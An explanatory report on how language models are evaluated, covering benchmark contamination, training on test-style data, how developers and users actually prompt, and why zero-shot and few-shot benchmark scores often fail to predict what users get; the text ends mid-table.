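A model's training data can also contain solved examples. If it includes the test questions, the model may have memorised the answers and would then score lower on new questions. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) studied a less obvious problem, in which the training data contains other solved examples of the same task. A model trained on thousands of labelled film reviews is hardly zero-shot at labelling film reviews, even if the prompt has no examples and every test review is new.

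Researchers tested 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on 16 classification datasets. Few developers publish their training data, so the researchers relied mainly on dates, because training data collected before a dataset came out normally can't include it. They counted how often each model beat the rule of always giving the most common label. In both zero-shot and few-shot tests, models beat this rule significantly more often on datasets released before developers collected the training data.

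Newer datasets might just be harder. To guard against this, Li and Flanigan left out tests known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM8K. They also checked that models fine-tuned on each dataset did no worse on the newer ones.

When asked, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 models could write out training examples for many of the older tasks, which is more direct evidence that they had seen those examples in training. One update also raised GPT-3's average score on datasets from before 2021 but lowered it on later ones, whereas a general improvement in following instructions should have raised both.

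The most dramatic result is less convincing. In 51 combinations of model and dataset with no sign of contamination, only one model significantly beat the simple rule in either setting. But many of these combinations involve open models such as GPT-J, which barely beat the rule on older datasets either, so their failures may only mean that they were weak.

It is also hard to tell how much contamination raises a score. Li and Flanigan found 33 examples for one test in the training data of Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA, and none for another. Vicuna improved on LLaMA by 10.6% on the first test and 10.3% on the second.

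### Practice with the test format

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined a broader practice that they consider legitimate, or at least unavoidable. Developers know which tests their models will face, and many add questions and answers in a similar style to the training data. This can raise scores even when the training data contains none of the actual test questions.

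They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights on MMLU and GSM8K, using five examples in the prompt. They then fitted a formula that separates the effect of a model's age from the effect of compute, the amount of calculation that went into its training:

```
accuracy = chance level
           + α × (log of compute above a threshold)
           + θ × (1 if trained after November 2023, otherwise 0)
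```

Newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same compute.

Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

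They also compared the multiple-choice format with a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees the list of options and the software checks which option's text the model considers the most probable continuation of the question. These are the sizes of the differences between newer and older models:

| Test and format | Difference before fine-tuning (points) | Difference after fine-tuning (points) |
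|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, written solutions | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science), multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (pick the best ending), multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | not reported |
| ARC, cloze | 0.1 | not reported |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | not reported |

None of the differences in the cloze format was statistically significant. Memorised test answers would be an unlikely explanation for this pattern, since the questions are the same in both formats.

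In a further experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the advantage themselves by fine-tuning copies of older models. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both groups on the same data then removed the difference.

Putting five examples in the prompt did not make up for a lack of training on data that resembles the tests. The Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little of it, did no better than guessing on MMLU even with the examples. After fine-tuning, they did about as well, relative to their training compute, as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models, which had looked far better before.

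### More ability, better elicitation or a familiar format?

Scores still rose steadily with compute after all this fine-tuning, so it hadn't made the models look alike by erasing the differences between large and small ones. The conclusion does assume that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as including similar data in its original training, and that every model receives enough fine-tuning that more would make no difference.

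Even if those assumptions hold, what the fine-tuning changed depends on the test. On MMLU, it probably made the older models more familiar with the format, which elicited knowledge they already had. Multiple-choice questions from other tests are unlikely to have taught them much of the law or medicine that MMLU covers, and they already matched the newer models in the cloze format.

The older models' MMLU scores therefore understated their knowledge, which made the progress between the older and newer models look larger than it was. The newer models' scores didn't necessarily overstate theirs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that, for a given amount of compute, fine-tuning all the models reduces the apparent progress since November 2023 to about a sixth of its size.

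On GSM8K, by contrast, training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can teach a model some mathematics as well as how to set out answers. The equal scores after fine-tuning show that the older models could learn what the newer ones could already do, but not that they had the ability all along. Without fine-tuning, the newer models would have given users more correct solutions. It seems fair to call much of that difference ability, although it may be narrow and work best on problems like those in GSM8K.

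Research on other models also suggests that training in one format doesn't always help with another. *Amuro and Char* (2024) reports that when researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on classification tasks, its performance on tasks that require writing text fell by 61.0% on average. Fine-tuning the model on writing tasks left its classification performance about the same.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to use individual facts during training. The model could typically complete a sentence with a fact after 70,000 training steps, but it needed 99,000 to pick the fact from a list and far longer to judge whether a statement of it was true. Even when the model could use a fact in one kind of task, it often could not use it in another by the expected point in training. If knowledge is partly tied to the task, a multiple-choice score and a cloze (sentence-completion)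 score may both be correct, and neither measures the model's "real" knowledge.

Testing a model with new questions detects different problems from testing it with new formats. When a tester keeps the prompt but replaces the questions, the score will fall if it depended on a lucky choice of prompt or on memorised answers, but not if the model is merely well practised in that format. To detect the effect of that practice, the tester has to keep the questions and change how the prompt presents them, as tests with many wordings do.

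## How do ordinary users and developers actually prompt?

Most prompts that developers write into software contain no solved examples. The prompts people type into chat products seem to contain them even less often, though the evidence there is thinner. These findings come from published code and from chat logs that users agreed to share.

### Prompts in software

Developers often write a prompt template, which combines fixed text with placeholders that the program fills in each time it runs. In a music app, the fixed text might tell the model to recommend songs, and a placeholder would take the user's request, such as "light music for bedtime".

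Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, analysed 2,163 templates from open-source applications, including some from Uber and Microsoft. Other researchers had collected the prompts from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in January 2024. Mao and colleagues kept English prompts from projects that had at least five stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and a recent update. They then had the model Llama 3 70B identify the parts of each template:

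| Part of the template | Share of templates with it (%) |
|---|---|
| Task instruction | 86.7 |
| Context | 56.2 |
| Output format or style | 39.7 |
| Constraints | 35.7 |
| Role for the model | 28.4 |
| Steps to follow | 27.5 |
| Examples | 19.9 |

Examples were the least common of the seven. Two people checked the labels on a random 5% of the templates, or about 108. On average, 86% of the parts Llama identified were right, and in 66% of the templates every part was right. Both figures measure precision, so they don't show how many examples Llama missed. Only about 20 of the checked templates would have had examples, too few to say how accurate that label was.

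The 19.9% also includes templates that are not few-shot in the usual sense. Mao and colleagues define the category as examples of what the response should look like, and illustrate it with a template that contains two sample blog topics. Such samples show the model a format but don't pair a question with its answer.

*Prompts in the Wild* collected 57,640 prompts from Python code on GitHub and used GPT-4.1 to look for 12 prompting techniques in each. Giving the model a role, such as "travel writer", accounted for over 45% of all technique uses. Asking for machine-readable output accounted for 12.9%, and giving examples that showed only the output accounted for 3.34%.

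These are shares of technique uses, not of prompts, so a prompt that assigns a role and also shows a sample output counts as two uses. The paper's discussion gives no percentage for examples that include both input and output, but they can't account for more than 10.34%, the share of the third most common technique, breaking the task into steps.

This is enough to work out a ceiling. GPT-4.1 gave one yes-or-no label per technique per prompt, so there can't be more role assignments than prompts. If role assignments make up at least 45% of all uses, the average prompt has at most 2.22 uses:

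```
technique uses per prompt             ≤ 1 / 0.45      = 2.22
prompts with input-output examples    ≤ 2.22 × 10.34% = 23%
prompts with output-only examples     ≤ 2.22 × 3.34%  = 7.4%
```

GPT-4.1 therefore found no input-output examples in at least three-quarters of these prompts. The 23% figure is an upper limit, so the true share of few-shot prompts could be well below it.

The researchers checked the technique labels on 100 prompts, 1,200 labels in all, and found 98.5% of them correct. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of the labels record only that a prompt doesn't use a technique. In four of the 18 errors, GPT-4.1 had overlooked output examples. It found such examples in at most about 7% of prompts, so it may be missing a substantial share of them.

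Both datasets cover only public code, and companies may write their private prompts differently. *Prompts in the Wild* is also limited to Python programs that use one of two common programming tools. Its search did not target the separate template type that one of these tools, LangChain, has for few-shot prompts. Neither dataset is weighted by traffic, so an unused hobby project counts as much as an application with millions of users.

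Some examples enter the prompt only when the program runs. One program in *Prompts in the Wild* downloads a person's tweets and prompts the model to write a new one in the same style. The published code contains a placeholder where the tweets will go. The labelling instructions required GPT-4.1 to count placeholders for examples as examples, but that works only if the placeholder's name or the surrounding text makes its purpose clear.

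Developers may leave out examples because an instruction often achieves the same result. Mao and colleagues tested 15 filled-in templates that described the desired output in JSON, a data format that programs can read. Llama 3 returned only the JSON in 40% of cases, and GPT-4o in 87%. Adding a sentence that told the models to write nothing else raised both to 100%. The test was small, but it fits the earlier evidence that instructions can often fix the answer format without examples.

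Developers' zero-shot prompts usually contain more than a question. Only 4% of the prompts in *Prompts in the Wild* contained the task and nothing else, and the average prompt had nearly seven distinct parts, such as a role, a length limit or a slot for the user's text. A benchmark prompt with a one-line instruction is therefore unlike most developers' prompts, even when both are zero-shot.

### What people type into chat products

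The best-known study of how non-experts write prompts is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023). In it, ten people without AI expertise tried to improve a cooking chatbot, built on GPT-3, by changing its prompt. They rarely gave the model examples and mostly told it what to do, as they would instruct another person.

They also tended to try ideas as they occurred to them and to draw broad conclusions from one success or failure. Someone who works this way could easily add an example, see one bad reply and remove the example.

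Ten people are too few to estimate how common any habit is, and chat products have changed a lot since 2023. The participants were also designing a chatbot for other people, so they were as much novice developers as ordinary users.

Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, gave a 45-minute lesson that required no background in computer science. It probably made participants better at telling a model what they wanted a program to do, but the effect was modest.

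Chat logs record what people type when no researcher has set them a task. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, the most widely used public collection, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. It started with one million conversations and has since grown to 4.8 million.

Measurements of how often ordinary chat prompts contain examples are hard to find. The closest figure comes from Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), who used a model in *The Garden of Forking Prompts* to identify 275,635 story requests in WildChat and label what each contained. They describe examples as rare. They also tracked how people revised their prompts. Only 4,331 of 165,846 changes (2.6%) were to a prompt that contained an example, compared with 83% to prompts with instructions and 78% to prompts with a premise for the story.

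The 2.6% is a share of changes, so someone who revised a prompt a hundred times counts a hundred times as much as someone who revised theirs once. It also covers only stories, and only prompts of at least 20 words. Shorter prompts have little room for examples, so including them would probably lower the figure.

WildChat's users aren't typical, either. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared them with about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Even among people who were active on ten days or fewer, the subjects of conversation differed greatly:

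| Subject | Bing Copilot, least active users (% of conversations) | WildChat, least active users (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5 | 21.6 |
| Programming | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Shopping | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Overall, WildChat's users most resembled the most active Copilot users. Hicke and Tomlinson had to identify WildChat users by scrambled IP addresses, which don't track individuals reliably, but this matters less when comparing the two groups. Many of the later WildChat prompts repeat the same template for tasks such as translation, which suggests that programs sent them rather than people chatting.

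Counting the examples in WildChat prompts would probably overestimate how many examples ordinary users give. On Copilot, simple factual questions, which rarely call for examples, made up 62% of tasks at the start of a six-month study and still 49% at the end.

People might still pick up few-shot prompting with practice. Hicke and Tomlinson didn't count examples in prompts, but they followed the same Copilot users over time and found that their habits barely changed. The users' sentences became 6% to 10% longer, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 2% at most. Light and heavy users differed by about ten times as much, and had from the beginning. Copilot's users as a group changed more than individuals did, mainly because newcomers had different habits.

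Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found a similar pattern in the opening messages of 7,955 WildChat users. People settled on ways of phrasing requests within a few conversations, and the phrasings they had used early on were 5 to 50 times as likely to recur. These habits could still change, since users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to experiment again. But given these results, someone who starts out without giving examples is unlikely to begin giving them on their own.

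The same chat data suggest that users also use other deliberate techniques less often than developers do. Fewer than 10% of the conversations assigned the model a role, compared with 28.4% of the software templates that Mao and colleagues studied.

### When the model receives more than the user typed

Chat products usually place a system prompt, which the user doesn't see, before the user's first message. If it contains examples, the model receives a few-shot prompt even when the user types a zero-shot request. The same happens when an application inserts the user's request into a template that contains examples. Somebody who types "light music for bedtime" into a music app can't tell whether the developer has added three sample requests and replies.

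The person who writes a chatbot's hidden system prompt may not be a software developer. *EduWild* (2026) describes 217 chatbots with system prompts written by 85 teachers and other educators. Students and others used 35 of the chatbots through shared links. The educators had attached reference files, such as a syllabus, marking guide or textbook, to 91% of these. Textbooks often contain worked examples, so the model could receive several examples along with a student's short question.

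Users also supply examples without thinking of them as examples. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) examined the longest prompts in WildChat and found mostly attempts to get around the model's safety rules, coding requests, and writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text or code. A user who pastes in three old newsletters and asks for a fourth has shown the model what the output should look like, and one who pastes in a few customer emails with the replies to them has written a few-shot prompt.

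Whether such prompts count as few-shot depends on the definition. Deshmukh and colleagues label a "story stub", a piece of a story for the model to build on, separately from examples. About 27% of the changes they tracked were to prompts with a stub, ten times the share for prompts with examples. A stub shows the model a style and a cast of characters, but it isn't a solved instance of the task.

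Earlier turns in a conversation can also serve as examples. Suppose a shop owner asks for a product description, has the model shorten it, and then asks for a description of a different product. The latest message contains no example, but the conversation already includes a request and an approved answer. The Copilot conversations in Hicke and Tomlinson's daily samples averaged 4.6 messages, counting both sides, so there was often at least one earlier exchange to learn from. A count based on opening messages misses these examples.

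People don't always keep the earlier exchange, though. When WildChat users sent a revised version of a story prompt, 94% of the time they did so in a different conversation, where the model no longer had the previous story. (This figure leaves out follow-up requests such as "make it about a cat", which people make within the same conversation.)

Developers can write both sides of a conversation themselves to show the model how to reply. About 5% of the prompts in *Prompts in the Wild* that used OpenAI's chat interface had more than three messages, and in just over half of those, user and assistant messages alternated. Some of these may be records of real conversations, which the model receives in the same form as invented ones.

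A developer may also let software choose the examples. With DSPy, an open-source tool from 2023, the developer describes the task and supplies some data and a way to score the answers, and the program searches for a good prompt. It can add examples that led to high scores. The developer's code might then contain no examples, even though every prompt the model receives has several. A search for finished prompts on GitHub would miss these prompts, so the published counts may understate how often developers' products use few-shot prompts.

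### How far the shorthand holds

Users probably type zero-shot prompts, without examples, most of the time. We can be much less sure that the model's full input is zero-shot, because system prompts, pasted text and earlier turns may contain examples. People outside the companies that run chat products can't easily check how often they do.

Developers don't generally write few-shot prompts. About four in five of the prompt templates that Mao and colleagues studied had no examples, and the zero-shot share may be even higher because they counted sample outputs as examples. The prompts that developers typed into ChatGPT were also mostly zero-shot.

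Examples seem more common in developers' templates than in users' messages, although the available figures are counts of such different things that their ratio means little. A few-shot prompt probably comes from a developer, but most developers' prompts still seem to be zero-shot.

A developer who tests several prompts may settle on a zero-shot one or find that five examples work better, and the product's users benefit either way. A tester who wants to represent a particular product's users therefore needs its system prompt and any examples the product adds.

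## Does a test score predict what ordinary users get?

A model's test score poorly predicts how well people do with the model's help. Leaving solved examples out of the test prompt does little to fix this, because a benchmark question still differs from a user's request in other ways. The question is usually carefully worded and contains everything the model needs, and nobody has to interpret the reply.

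### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave people multiple-choice questions from MMLU and had them find the answers by chatting with a model. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement, and the model was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the main study, 650 people in the United States each answered three questions alone and nine with a model's help, and earned ten cents for every correct answer. They could see the full question but couldn't copy it into the chat, so they had to write their own messages.

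The researchers also tested each model alone in three ways, asking every question 50 times:

- zero-shot, with a single letter as the only permitted answer
- 5-shot, again with only a letter permitted
- free text, where the prompt was just the question and its options, and GPT-4o then found the answer in whatever the model wrote

The free-text prompt has no examples, so it is zero-shot too. These are the accuracies in percent. The last column is for people who could use the chat straight away:

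| Model and subject | Zero-shot, letter | 5-shot, letter | Zero-shot, free text | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 73 | 74 | 99 | 78 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high-school maths | 51 | 49 | 85 | 41 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 45 | 44 | 73 | 28 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 91 | 96 | 97 | 55 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 71 | 80 | 72 | 73 | 79 |
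| Llama, elementary maths | 45 | 43 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
| Llama, high-school maths | 32 | 30 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| Llama, college maths | 35 | 30 | 41 | 40 | 46 |
| Llama, physics | 53 | 57 | 62 | 46 | 67 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 40 | 31 | 49 | 79 | 72 |

A second group tried each question alone before using the chat and got similar scores. Across both groups, the scores of people using the model differed on average by 21 points from the 5-shot letter scores, about 20 from the zero-shot letter scores, and 10 from the free-text scores.

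Removing the examples barely changed the error, while letting the model write freely halved it. In a chat, a model can write out its working, which it can't do when it has to answer with a letter. As a predictor of people's scores with a model, their scores without one were off by about 16 points, and the letter scores were off by even more.

Free-text scores still overstated what people got with GPT-4o by 7 to 21 points in four of the five subjects. On moral scenarios, they understated what people got with Llama by 23 points, but those people were probably relying on their own judgement, since people without a model did at least as well.

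Free-text accuracy also only weakly predicted which questions people would get right. Across questions, its correlation with people's accuracy was about 0.45. If the two had differed only by chance, the correlation would have been about 0.9.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the person typing more or less the original question and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong one in 21%, and no clear answer in the rest. Often the person had asked a related but different question, such as a maths problem with essential information missing.

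The ban on copying probably widened the gap. The researchers defend it by arguing that people with their own questions usually have no text to copy. That is reasonable for many requests, but a student with a homework sheet can paste in the whole problem, and the free-text score may then be a good prediction of the student's results.

### Medical advice

The gap was larger when people had to describe a situation rather than ask a set question. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Medicine*) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They then chose a response on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had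 considered.

One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Doctors had decided in advance which course of action was right and which conditions were relevant.

When the models received the whole scenario and the questions directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

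The transcripts show two places where information was lost. A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later.

More than half of the loss came afterwards, between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better at picking out the right ones than if they had chosen at random. (Naming one relevant condition was enough to score, so if the models alone gave longer lists than people did, that would account for part of the gap.)

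Doctors also don't always take good advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), when a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, with five examples in the prompt. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. Using a model to play the patient didn't predict the results either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios that were hard for them were not the ones that were hard for real people.

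All three models date from 2024, and the participants were imagining symptoms rather than feeling them. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to do so.

### A request that arrives in pieces

Users often leave something out of their first message and add it later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured how this affects a model's answers by giving it the same task either all at once or in pieces over several messages (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025).

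One of the tasks is a school maths problem. Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages can supply the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers before the message about melting will probably give three hours, and then has to abandon that answer.

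Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces, and after each reply it chose which one to reveal next and worded it to suit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The researchers tested 15 models this way on 600 tasks of six kinds, running each task ten times. As a control, they also put all the pieces into one message as a list.

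These are the results for GPT-4.1, with every task scored from 0 to 100:

| Task | Whole request | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Call software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solve a maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
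| Summarise about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% of their original value when the request came in pieces. With all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

The models also became less consistent. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled, while its good runs got only 16% worse. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then keep relying on it. Repeating every piece of the request in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when given the whole request at once.

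Real users rarely reveal exactly one fact per message, but in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. Laban and colleagues expect losses with real users to be larger, because their simulated user never wandered off the subject and always had the necessary information. That isn't certain, since a real person can also notice a mistake and point it out.

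### Newer models

Later models still lose accuracy when a request comes in pieces, though the loss may be shrinking. When Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onwards, the loss was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok scored highest on whole requests, as in an ordinary test, but Luna lost less in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports similar results for systems that look up documents before answering.

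Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies were lowering their scores, by replacing each reply with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose only 2.7 points on average. They rose 22.3 points on calling software functions but fell 13.3 points on writing code, presumably because the earlier drafts were useful there.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions from real patients instead of a simulated user. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on their first follow-ups, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's lead therefore shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. Follow-up questions may be harder than first questions, so this is weaker evidence than a test that gives a model the same task in two ways.

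### When people do as well as the model

People using a model sometimes do as well as the model alone. In ChatBench, people using Llama for maths did about as well as Llama did when answering alone in free text. They did better than Llama on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, people did better on 15% of questions and worse on 57%. A weaker model makes more mistakes for people to catch, and they caught some of them.

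Time and a choice of models may help too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions, access to several models and, in some cases, many hours to work. They compared the novices' scores with zero-shot scores for models of the same kind. The models alone often did better, but the novices matched them on one benchmark and clearly beat them on another. A few participants found questions from the second benchmark online, which may partly explain that result.

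Expertise doesn't guarantee an advantage over the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A test score can therefore be too high or too low to reflect what a model's users get, depending on the task and on what they can contribute.

### What a zero-shot test is still good for

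Zero-shot tests are reasonable to use because they are inexpensive and repeatable. They are also closer to ordinary chat use than few-shot tests are, since people rarely type solved examples.

Cost is a strong argument for testing with fixed prompts instead of users. Base pay alone for the 650 people in the main ChatBench study was $3,250, for two models and a few hundred questions. With a fixed prompt, an evaluator can put the same questions to a new model in an afternoon. Models are also easier to compare this way, because none gets a more careful or talkative group of users.

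Such comparisons can still misstate the size of the difference between models. In free text, GPT-4o led Llama by an average of 25 points, but among people using the models the lead was 9 points, or 5 if they tried the question alone first. GPT-4o's users did better in all five subjects, so the test scores gave the right ranking but greatly exaggerated the gap, which matters to a company choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one.

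The evidence that zero-shot prompts are closer to chat use is weaker than it sounds. With letter-only answers, ChatBench's zero-shot scores were about one point closer to people's results than its 5-shot scores, a difference too small to matter. Zero-shot scores on the free-text test were much closer, but nobody ran a few-shot version of that test, so the improvement may come entirely from letting the model write out its reasoning. These results support OpenAI's preference for prompts that invite reasoning more than its preference for leaving out examples.

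Someone who types a benchmark question word for word into a chatbot may not get the benchmark result. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat products and through the API, the connection that software uses and most evaluators test. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. Adding published versions of the products' hidden system prompts didn't reliably remove the difference, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both routes used exactly the same model.

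That difference is small compared with the losses from incomplete requests and misread replies. A zero-shot score with free-text answers is decent evidence of how a model handles a complete, well-written question. To estimate how often the public would end up with the right answer, an evaluator also needs to know what people leave out and how they use the reply, and the lack of examples in the prompt doesn't show either.

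## Which setting do evaluators choose, and why?

AI companies have traditionally put examples in the prompt when testing base models, but they now mostly use zero-shot prompts to test the models they release. Safety evaluators want to know what a skilled person could get a model to do, so they use examples whenever examples raise the score. Evaluators also tend to reuse earlier settings, because a new score is easiest to interpret next to an old one obtained the same way.

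### Why MMLU became a 5-shot test

Before GPT-3, researchers usually fine-tuned a model for a benchmark before testing it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) designed MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, for zero-shot and few-shot prompts because they wanted to measure what models had already learned in pretraining. They also considered this closer to the way we examine people.

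"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects and set aside five in each subject as examples. Every model gets the same examples, which keeps the results consistent. Evaluators can use another 1,540 questions to choose their settings, leaving about 14,000 for the test.

The prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about the subject, shows up to five of them with answers, and ends with the test question and the word "Answer:". The software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the answer, without reading any text from the model. This suits base models, which may not state an answer clearly.

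The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% with examples and about 37.7% without. This method always yields a letter, so unreadable answers can't explain any of the six-point gap. The three smaller GPT-3 models scored about 25% in both settings, no better than guessing.

Few-shot testing was still standard when OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's MMLU score as 86.4% with five examples. The number of examples varied across the other tests, from none for Python coding to 25 for school science.

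The number of examples also varied between models on the same test. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM both scored 85.2% in school science, but GPT-3.5 had 25 examples and PaLM had eight. On grade-school maths, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had five examples, but only GPT-4's result is labelled "chain-of-thought".

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

In December 2023, Google reported that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU. The text of its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), compares this with a previous best of 86.4%, GPT-4's 5-shot score. Gemini Ultra's own 5-shot score was 83.7%.

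To get 90.0%, Google had the model write 32 reasoned answers to each question. If enough of them agreed, Google used the most common answer; otherwise, it used the single answer the model gave without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions.

*Gemini* gives enough detail to compare the two models in four ways:

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Leader |
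|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| One answer without written reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 points |
| 32 reasoned answers | 85.0 | about 87.3 | GPT-4 by about 2.3 points |
| 32 reasoned answers with the fallback | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points |

OpenAI measured GPT-4's 5-shot score, and Google measured GPT-4's other scores. Gemini Ultra scored higher than GPT-4 only with the fallback, which added five points to Gemini Ultra's score and almost nothing to GPT-4's. Google's explanation is that written reasoning can make answers worse when a model's attempts are inconsistent.

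The choice of method also determined whether Gemini Ultra passed a symbolic threshold, the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts on MMLU. Google called Gemini Ultra the first model to reach human-expert performance on the benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues had based their estimate on the scores of top exam candidates where available, and otherwise on educated guesses.

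The last comparison is fair because Google used the same method on both models, but it doesn't represent ordinary use. The method requires 32 answers to each of the 14,079 test questions, or about 450,000 answers. The 90.0% score also seems to come from Gemini Ultra before its final training as a product, because *Gemini* marks some scores as coming from the finished version for developers, but not this one.

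The grade-school maths results mix methods even more. Gemini Ultra scored 94.4% with a vote over 32 answers, GPT-4 scored 92.0% with fine-tuning and five worked examples, and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 88.0% zero-shot.

### Why OpenAI moved to zero-shot prompts

OpenAI published *simple evals* to show how it had obtained the accuracy figures it released with its models. It treats few-shot prompts as a leftover from base models and associates them with models that were worse at following instructions. It prefers a plain instruction, such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem", with room for written reasoning, because it considers this closer to realistic use.

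OpenAI made an exception for DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, and kept it 3-shot even for the reasoning model o3. *simple evals* doesn't explain why. The examples may be there to show the model how brief to be, because DROP's scoring rewards overlap with a short reference answer, and a correct answer in a long sentence can lose marks. Keeping three examples also made the new scores easier to compare with GPT-4's original score.

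The library's results table also lists other companies' models, with their prompts marked "unknown". It gives Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5-shot MMLU score, 83.7%, next to zero-shot scores for OpenAI's own models. Google's announcement gave 90.0% for the same model. OpenAI stopped updating the table for new models in July 2025.

### A mixed suite: Tülu 3

The change from few-shot to zero-shot testing was gradual. Lambert, who helped train the open model Tülu 3 in 2024, recalls that many of its tests were still a mixture. These are the settings for nine of the tests that the team used during development:

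| Test | Task | Examples | Written reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0 | Yes |
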